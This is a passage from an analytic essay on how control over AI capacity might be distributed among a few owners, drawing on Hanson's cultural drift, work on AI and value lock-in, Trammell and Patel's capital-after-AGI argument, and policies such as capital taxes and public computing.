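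*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by someone who interviewed Hanson, quotes at length his argument that a culture stays well adapted only if variety and selection are strong enough relative to the speed at which its surroundings and its own norms change. A few centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures living close to subsistence, and plague or invasion could destroy a community that made too many mistakes. Those cultures merged into a few hundred national ones and then, in his view, into a single culture shared by elites worldwide. Wealth and peace now let bad norms survive, while the economy doubles in less than 20 years and people admire activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to survival. Hanson sees falling birth rates as the clearest symptom. He expects innovation to stop within 50 to 100 years and insular groups with many children, such as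 the Amish, to repopulate the world over the following centuries.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* finds the predicted end of innovation the weakest step, since better research institutions or AI could make up for a smaller population. It also asks from whose perspective any of this is a problem. If the Amish replace a culture that can't sustain itself, selection is working as it should. Hanson replied that people value things about their culture that would disappear with it. So "maladaptive" in his sense means unlikely to last, which is not the same as bad. An AI owner that gave half its capacity to hospitals would be maladapted if this let rivals displace it.

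### Are a few AI owners more like firms or like civilisations?

Hanson (2025) uses companies as a smaller example that is easier to study. He says most firms die within about five years, and the biggest stay in the S&P 500 for only about 20 years. He thinks they die mainly because their cultures go bad. To show how much culture matters, he notes that tangible assets account for only about 10% of the biggest firms' stock value and attributes the rest to culture. This overstates culture's share, because the rest also includes patents, brands and expected growth.

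Managers have the power and the incentive to stop this decay, but they often fail. The host of The Jim Rutt Show, who had led two corporate turnarounds, guessed that perhaps a third of turnarounds succeed, and Hanson suspected the figure was lower. Hanson says industry improves anyway because good firms replace bad ones. The largest cultures lack this safeguard because they are few and rarely die.

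AI owners, like firms, have identifiable leaders, and their AI workforce would follow instructions exactly, which removes one source of decay. But like civilisations, they are few and would rarely be replaced. At the turnover rate of the richest American families of 1982, about one of five owners would be replaced every 13 years, compared with 50 replacements a year among a thousand firms that each last 20 years. Replacement among five owners would therefore be much too slow to correct frequent changes of aims.

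Empires may be a closer comparison, because they were few and large but still fought each other. In *our eight great contests*, Hanson writes that empires rose and fell over about 300 years, and that they often seem to have fallen because their own norms decayed. If this very broad generalisation is right, competition between a few great powers did not stop them from losing the norms that had made them strong.

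Hanson is more hopeful about AI. In *the end of culture*, he suggests that cultural drift might end soon after AI systems replace humans throughout the economy, because capitalism already runs most of the AI world. But when AI systems obey their owners, competition would correct the owners' aims only if owners whose aims put them at a competitive disadvantage regularly lost their AI capacity.

### Random changes and changes with a direction

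Readers of Hanson's blog have objected to his use of the word "drift". Genetic drift is strong only in small populations, whereas a huge number of people share the culture he describes. It also has no preferred direction, while he describes a steady movement towards fewer children. Some readers suggested that this movement is selection at a lower level, in which ideas spread at the expense of the groups that hold them. Hanson replied that by drift he means change that selection does not constrain. This clarifies the term, but random and directed changes would affect AI owners differently.

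The objection about population size doesn't apply to five owners, but the objection about direction does. Suppose there are two possible aims, and a principal has a 1% chance of switching each year. The table shows the chance that it holds its original aim after a given time, depending on whether it can switch back.

| Years | Switches in both directions | Switches in one direction only |
|---|---|---|
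| 10 | 91% | 90% |
| 30 | 77% | 74% |
| 100 | 57% | 37% |
| 300 | 50% | 5% |

Whether owners switch aims at random or mostly in one direction makes little difference for the first few decades. After three centuries of random switching, an owner is equally likely to have either aim, whichever one they started with. Under directed switching, nearly all owners have the same aim by then, and an observer could have predicted it without knowing who owned what. Directed switching might result from something that affects everyone with great power, such as constant flattery or fear of losing control.

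Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, accepts that partly random cultural differences can last, as Christianity in Europe and Islam in the Middle East have for more than a thousand years. Over longer periods, he gives more weight to technology, which favours some kinds of society over others. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society would have changed less than half as much between 10,000 BC and AD 1000. But he adds that random changes might become relatively more important if selection became much weaker. In the formula above, too, a lower δ makes changes of aims matter more, even if they become no more frequent.

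### Does freedom from competition make aims worse?

Millidge is pessimistic about the effects of weaker competition. When organisms have slack, meaning they can survive without following the best competitive strategy, they tend to change at random. Most changes away from an optimum are for the worse, so the organisms become less fit and develop strange traits that people wouldn't value either. In his account, kindness and fairness come from competition, because groups that cooperate defeat groups that don't.

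The claim about fitness is convincing where changes are random. If a principal already invests the fraction that makes it grow fastest, any change to that fraction slows it down. But owners can use slack deliberately, for instance to keep humans in charge of important decisions even though this slows growth somewhat. Someone who measured only growth would mistake that choice for decay.

One commenter on the talk agrees that slack doesn't reliably produce good values, but says competition doesn't either, because no natural force does. Someone who replied largely accepts this but maintains that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution. Weak selection would therefore remove a pressure that sometimes favours good aims and sometimes eliminates them.

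### How AI could keep an aim fixed

Much of this worry assumes that aims change unless something keeps them fixed. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI able to do everything humans can would make it possible to keep them fixed for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean that an important feature of the long-run future is uncertain before some point in time and much less uncertain afterwards. It mostly leaves open how likely lock-in is.

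To keep its aim fixed, an institution would first need a sufficiently detailed record of it. Writing preserves too little, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. An AI system, or a digital copy of a human brain, could answer such questions, and it could discuss difficult cases at length with its creators before they died.

The record must then survive hardware faults. If an institution keeps five copies of each bit, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks, a majority of the copies will be wrong only about once in 100,000 checks. Computations can use the same method: several machines perform each step and pass on the most common result. The extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. A meteorite could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also spread copies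 around the world. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

Storing an aim perfectly doesn't guarantee that an AI system will keep acting on it. The system has to learn new facts, which could alter its goals if they aren't cleanly separated from the rest of its thinking. Finnveden and colleagues propose frequently resetting systems to a tested state and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system, present the evidence to each in a different order and let them compare their conclusions.

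A majority vote among copies protects well against random changes. If each of nine copies has an independent 10% chance of having changed its aim, a majority will have changed in only about one vote in 1,100. But if the copies have a 10% chance of meeting an argument that changes all nine, voting does not reduce that risk. As with luck among owners, averaging works only when the errors are independent. A cautious institution could avoid such arguments, and in the extreme case stop all progress in philosophy, which would let it preserve even an incoherent aim.

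AI systems don't age, so they need no successors. Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage solid. They are less certain that AI systems would stay aligned while learning, but they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all internal causes of change.

### Owners who change their minds

Obedient AI systems follow their principal's wishes even when those wishes change, so obedience alone doesn't fix the principal's aim. To fix it, the principal would have to instruct the systems to ignore its later wishes, and *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that perhaps almost nobody would do this.

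An owner might still fix its aim permanently by degrees, securing its position for a few decades, then for a few centuries, and growing more certain of its views along the way. Finnveden and colleagues also note that a society with a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year will eventually enter one. If each owner had a 1% chance per year of fixing its aim permanently, about half would have done so after 69 years. Aims that attract people who want permanence would then spread at the expense of others without making anyone's capacity grow faster, because open-minded owners could adopt such an aim but nobody could give it up.

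### Quarrels over succession

A human owner can also die without making their aims permanent, and the successor may want something else. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Longer lives alone might therefore do little to stabilise aims if owners lost power as often as dictators do.

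If an owner changed every 20 years and each successor had a 20% chance of abandoning the original aim, the aim would have a 33% chance of surviving five successions. An AI trustee that carried out the founder's wishes could avoid this risk if the heirs accepted its authority, but they might fight over who could instruct it or what the founder had meant. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several AI interpreters settle such disagreements before anyone acts on them. This would help with unclear wording, unless a board could replace the interpreters.

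### What changes when no owner dominates

The argument that an institution could resist outside attack assumes a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which could watch everyone else and stop them from building a rival. If five owners had comparable power, none of them could do that. Nazi Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before it lost a war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. An AI owner that was similarly defeated might leave a perfect record of its aim but no capacity to pursue it.

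Rivalry also makes stability harder to maintain. A dominant institution could protect its aims by using slow, heavily supervised AI systems or halting technological progress, but a principal with rivals would lose ground by doing so. As with generosity, this disadvantage would matter mainly during rapid growth. If testing and supervision reduced a principal's gains by 10% while capacity doubled every year, the disadvantage would outweigh luck after about 55 years, assuming principals' holdings fluctuated relative to one another as much as large American fortunes do.

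Even so, Finnveden and colleagues think values might stabilise without a dominant institution or much deliberate effort. This could happen if there were no major technologies left to invent, people no longer aged, and anyone could easily align AI with any goal. AI systems would also have to be equally good at gaining power whatever their final goals, which would be the case if principals converged on the same growth strategy.

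Whether an owner keeps its aim throughout the expansion depends heavily on how fast capacity grows. If capacity doubles yearly, the 13 doublings to the Earth's limit take 13 years, and an owner with a 1% yearly chance of permanently abandoning its aim has an 88% chance of still holding it at the end. At 2% yearly growth, the doublings take about 455 years, and the chance falls to 1%. A promise to be generous after the expansion would therefore be fairly credible if growth were fast, but would have almost no credibility if growth were slow, unless the owner had fixed its aim in advance.

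Fixed aims would make selection more effective wherever some aims slow growth. With *u* at zero, the formula gives the faster-growing aim all the capacity if growth lasts long enough, however small its advantage. If the aims don't affect growth, fixing them preserves the mix of aims at that time, although the owners' shares may still change by chance. A generous owner could then keep its promise for millions of years, but a cruel or badly worded aim could last just as long. If aims wander, no such promise is reliable, but a cruel owner or its successor might still change course.

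## Does the starting allocation of control decide the outcome?

If aims stay fixed and selection among owners is weak, the initial distribution of capacity best predicts which aims will prevail. Under pure genetic drift, a variant's chance of fixation equals its starting share, because every individual is equally likely to become the ancestor of the entire later population.

The same holds for owners who win capacity from one another in fair bets. Suppose two owners repeatedly bet one unit of capacity on a fair coin toss until one of them has everything. Neither gains on average, so an owner that starts with 20% of the total still holds 20% on average at the end. Because it ends with either everything or nothing, it must win 20% of the time.

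In the log-ratio model, a small starting share is less of a handicap. An owner that starts with 10% has a 26% chance of reaching 99% before its rival does, and one that starts with 20% has a 35% chance, so doubling the starting share raises the chance of winning but no longer doubles it.

### A better start compared with faster growth

We can compare a larger starting share with a growth advantage by expressing an owner's share as log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its capacity to everyone else's. A share of 10% has log odds of ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, and a share of 20% has log odds of ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, a difference of 0.81. A growth advantage of 2% a year adds 0.02 to the log odds each year, so an owner with that advantage takes about 40 years to go from 10% to 20%.

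The table uses this to calculate the chance that an owner starting with 10% will be ahead of a single rival starting with 90%, at a relative volatility of 30%.

| Years | No change | Start raised to 20% | Growth advantage of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 7% | 2% |
| 40 | 12% | 23% | 23% |
| 100 | 23% | 32% | 47% |
| 225 | 31% | 38% | 70% |

The starting allocation therefore matters more than growth over the next few decades, but less over the next few centuries. Imitation also makes the starting allocation more important, because a rival can copy a better strategy but not a larger initial holding. If the rival copies the strategy after three years, a growth advantage of 2% a year adds only 0.06 to the log odds.

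Strong selection reverses this advice. A growth advantage of 20% a year makes up for the smaller start in about four years. Measured in doublings instead of years, a principal that grows 5% faster than its rivals needs 23 doublings to close the same gap of 0.81. That is more than the 13 doublings left for energy use on Earth, but fewer than the 33 that might be left for AI capacity.

Catastrophes can also erase the starting allocation. If there is a 1% chance each year of a war or revolution that hands all capacity to new owners, the starting allocation has a 50% chance of surviving for 69 years. At 5% a year, that falls to about 14 years.

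Later redistribution works more gradually. Suppose a levy takes 2% of every owner's capacity each year and divides it equally among the owners. If nothing else changes, the gap between an owner's share and an equal share halves every 34 years. But whoever holds most of the capacity at the start may be able to prevent the levy.

### Would AI make ownership permanent?

For most of history, owners of capital have needed workers. An extra hammer is worth little without someone to use it, so as capital accumulates, its return falls and wages rise. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would end this correction because machines would do the workers' jobs too. They don't predict when full automation will arrive.

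Inequality of income would then follow inequality of capital. Economists often measure both with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel think it is well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

One prediction is that the world will end up controlled by people who start out richest, save most, invest roughly as the Kelly rule recommends, and can commit themselves and their heirs to continue. Of these, only initial wealth is part of the starting allocation. Saving, investing and making commitments are strategies, so the prediction combines a founder effect with selection among those who were rich early.

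Size could strengthen the founder effect. Large investors can afford to investigate private companies that small investors can't buy into, and the share of American corporate capital held by private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If each doubling of an owner's holdings relative to its rival's adds 1.4 percentage points a year to its growth advantage, later luck matters less because it has less time to compound. With a relative volatility of 30%, the combined effect of all future luck on the final outcome has a standard deviation of only 1.5 on the logarithmic scale. An owner that starts with 80% against 20% has a lead of 1.39 on that scale, and so has at least an 82% chance of being ahead at any later date. Without the benefit of size, that chance would fall towards 50% over the centuries.

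A year earlier, L Rudolf L argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that AI makes capital an increasingly general substitute for labour. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly everything people can.) The essay focuses more on incentives than on unequal savings. Societies would have less reason to care about people, while those already in power would become more effective and harder to dislodge.

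Commenters on L Rudolf L's essay doubted that power would become so permanent. One wrote that Roman emperors, medieval lords and 19th-century industrialists all lost positions that had seemed secure. Another pointed out that Google had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had its own chips, data and cash, yet had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. In these examples, a newcomer could succeed by attracting better people. If anyone with capital can buy equally good AI labour, newcomers can no longer succeed that way, although an owner can still bet on the wrong technology.

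A wealthy person may also own assets that contribute nothing to an automated economy, such as a house in Kansas City. Trammell and Patel note that homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Starting shares of wealth can therefore differ greatly from starting shares of AI capacity. Owners of useful assets could still lose them. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a question on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which some nobles make the law so complicated that the others lose their rights through due process instead of violence.

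In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) says he thinks the argument reaches its conclusion too quickly. He accepts that easier substitution could raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70% or 80%. But for the share to approach 100% while people still earn wages, the return on new capital must stay above what savers require, however much capital already exists. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes old equipment obsolete. If equipment loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, every additional machine must indefinitely return more than 33% a year.

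If Albrecht is right, people would still earn some wages to buy capital with, and newcomers would have a better chance. His objection is weaker for a contest among five giant owners. Obsolescence that affects them all equally doesn't change their relative shares, and they could still own most of the capital even if workers earned 20% or 30% of all income. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. One that matters here is that courts will keep protecting owners who can't defend themselves.

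### What the rest of humanity could bargain for

The starting allocation also affects everyone who owns no AI capacity, because their treatment may depend on what the owners need from them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this as a bargain between humanity and AI over one unit of resources. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed. People can therefore accept an agreement that leaves them worse off than before AI existed, if conflict would be even worse.

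Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the people who control it are the stronger party. Suppose they could produce 90% of their output without anyone else, and the rest of humanity could destroy 5% of it. The rest of humanity then has leverage worth 15% of all resources (10% + 5%). If it needs a third of the resources to live as well as before, controllers who don't care about it would never agree to give it that much. If AI has made resources so productive that a tenth is enough, a sufficient bargain becomes possible, although controllers with a strong bargaining position might concede less.

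In one of Mohseni's calculations, an elite 5% of the population controls computing and its supply chain. The AI's care for people runs from 0 to 1. At a care level of 0, the elite stays above its pre-AI standard until the AI can produce more than 92% of its output alone. The rest of the population needs a care level of 0.81 to stay above its own pre-AI standard when the AI can produce half of its output alone, and 0.96 when the AI can produce 90%.

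This is a worked example, not a general proof, and the care values depend on the units chosen. The gap between the groups also follows from Mohseni's assumptions that the rest have less bargaining power than the elite, and that in a conflict the rest lose 80% of their earlier welfare while the elite loses 20%. If the rest matched the elite in both respects, they too would need no care when the AI can produce half of its output alone.

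Mohseni proves a related result that helps explain why most people might have little bargaining power. If several identical groups can supply something the AI needs, they undercut one another until whichever group supplies it gets no more than it would without an agreement. A group therefore has leverage only if it controls something nobody else can supply. People without such control would depend on the principals' goodwill, so it would matter a great deal who the first principals were.

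### Could concentrated control turn out well?

There is a case for expecting the owners of AI to show more goodwill than past rulers did. Rulers have often abused people for practical reasons, as when Leopold II of Belgium wanted rubber from the Congo and Russian landowners lived off the labour of their serfs. An owner whose AI systems did all the work would gain much less from forced labour and could make everyone else rich while giving up little. Ignorance has also caused disasters. In 1959 a Soviet official promised to triple his region's meat deliveries and met the target partly by slaughtering breeding stock, which ruined later production. A truthful AI adviser would have warned Moscow. A secure owner would also have less reason to fear rivals, and might become kinder over decades of honest advice.

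Each step of this argument can fail. An owner who enjoys domination gains something from cruelty that no machine can replace. Others may order their advisers not to challenge their beliefs, or may never agree to correct a moral mistake, such as denying that some AI systems can suffer. The contest for control may also favour ruthless people before anyone becomes secure. The argument works best for one unchallenged owner, since five rivals would still have reason to fear one another.

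Suppose 5% of possible owners would use their power terribly. With a single owner, there is a 5% chance that all capacity serves terrible aims. With five equal owners, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them is terrible, but only about a 3 in 10 million chance that all five are. Five owners are safer if the decent ones can contain a terrible one, and more dangerous if any one of them can ruin the world.

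If luck alone later reduces the five to one, the winner still has a 5% chance of being terrible. Starting with five would delay the result and give the others time to act, but wouldn't change that chance. If a terrible owner were three times as likely to win as a decent one, the chance would rise to about 10%, and it would have been safer to pick a single owner at random.

### Ways to spread control

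Income is easier to spread than control. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares proposals by how much control over capital each gives citizens. A basic income gives them cash, a sovereign wealth fund has the state hold shares for them, and universal basic capital gives them shares of their own.

In the model, dispersed shares change who benefits from capacity, but they add principals only if shareholders can give orders. If five developers gave every citizen non-voting shares, the effective number of principals would stay at 4.5. Voting shares could make a developer's aims more representative, but millions of small shareholders would struggle to act together. Many might sell their shares, and if many others handed their votes to the same fund manager, that manager could become a new principal.

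Trammell and Ho also consider giving citizens kill switches, devices that would let each of them shut down or destroy a piece of valuable equipment. They admit this might sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous. In Mohseni's model, the switches would increase the losses people could impose on whoever controls AI, which is the leverage that remains when nobody needs their work.

Public computing power would add capacity under different control. Suppose a public programme had held 10% of the combined total at the end of 2025, alongside the five American developers. Under a single agency, the programme would have raised the effective number from 4.5 to 5.3. Divided among a hundred independent users, it would have raised the number to 5.6. But if the state could withdraw access, it would remain the principal, however many users it admitted. The programme would have needed about 680,000 H100-equivalents,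 more than SpaceXAI had, and would have to keep growing to maintain its share. If the developers tripled their capacity in a year while the programme added nothing, its share would fall from 10% to less than 4%.

A windfall commitment affects a firm's later growth without changing the starting allocation. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI firms promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. A firm that gave away 20% of its gains while capacity doubled yearly would lose about 10.5 percentage points of logarithmic growth a year. If capacity were as volatile as large American fortunes, the advantage of rivals that gave nothing would outweigh luck after 13 years. If every firm made the same promise, the disadvantage would disappear. Even then, recipients would gain control only if they received computing power or bought it with the money.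 It is also unclear who could make a firm keep its promise once the firm was richer than most states. Trammell and Ho describe a world in which owners make transfers because other owners demand it as a condition of cooperation, but say they know of nobody who proposes relying on this.

The policy Trammell and Patel favour most is a progressive tax on capital. In the log-ratio model, the tax slows an owner's growth as its lead increases, the opposite of a benefit of size. Suppose it lowers yearly growth by 1.4 percentage points for every doubling of the lead. If size also adds 1.4 points per doubling, the two effects cancel, and the contest proceeds as it would without either. If size brings no benefit, the tax halves the effect of any starting lead about every 35 years. An owner with a permanent 2% advantage then ends up with a median of 2.7 times its rival's capacity, instead of nearly all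 capacity. At a relative volatility of 30%, it is ahead 75% of the time.

The main obstacle to taxing capital is that it can move. Investors can leave their old machines in place and build all their new ones in the country with the lower tax. Trammell and Patel calculate that if an investor who starts with equal capital in two countries does this, the low-tax holding becomes twice as large as the other after about a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at a 100% return. A tax haven might then outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Even under a worldwide tax, investors could save less, and Albrecht argues that this would lower wages as long as production still needs workers.

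Other taxes avoid some of these problems. Governments could still tax consumption or land, a point Albrecht credits to the economist Basil Halperin. Land can't leave the country, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, which limits what such a tax can raise or redistribute. Taxing large inheritances might discourage saving less than taxing the living does, because about half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to live long enough to spend. But an inheritance tax wouldn't reach firms and states, which never leave an inheritance. Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum rate of spending, which would directly reduce the growth advantage of patient owners.

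Limits on mergers prevent sudden jumps in concentration, but one principal can still outgrow the others, and leases can move capacity without a merger. Breaking up a firm would reduce concentration. If OpenAI had become two equal and independent firms at the end of 2025, the effective number would have risen from 4.5 to 5.5. But if capacity doubled every year, it would quadruple during a two-year breakup lawsuit. The economist Paul Krugman describes low effective taxes on capital and weak or non-existent antitrust enforcement in the United States as both a cause and an effect of the power of a tiny elite.

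Some proposals would spread ownership by concentrating control. Trammell and Patel mention a 2025 proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies, or even one, which governments would regulate like utilities. Many more people could share the profits, but there would be fewer principals.

### More owners, less luck and more competition

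Adding independent owners would make luck less important, but it would also help selection favour whatever competition rewards. Suppose a fifth of owners follow a ruthless strategy with a 10% advantage in Moran's model. Their chance of eventually displacing everyone else rises steeply with the number of owners:

| Number of equal owners | Chance that the ruthless strategy takes over |
|---|---|
| 5 | 24% |
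| 25 | 42% |
| 50 | 62% |
| 100 | 85% |

The figures would be the same for a strategy that succeeded because others trusted it, so having more owners would be better if competition rewarded trustworthiness. A strategy's advantage may also change with the number of owners. When there are many bystanders, an owner gains less by harming a rival, but agreements to hold back are harder to reach.

Displacement on this scale would be slow. With a hundred owners, a strategy with a 10% advantage takes about 60 generations to spread from a fifth of owners to 99%, or 1,200 years if each owner lasts 20. For the first few decades, more owners would bring a wider mix of aims, and selection would have little time to narrow it. Faster growth among ruthless owners, or frequent seizures of weaker owners' capacity, would speed up displacement.

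A progressive tax could ease the trade-off. With the tax described above, a strategy that grows 2% faster levels off at a median of 2.7 times its rival's capacity. If each strategy had five independent holders instead of one, the ratio would vary less by chance, but its median would stay at 2.7. Both strategies would then survive, as long as a collector strong enough to tax the largest owner kept doing so and didn't become the largest owner itself.
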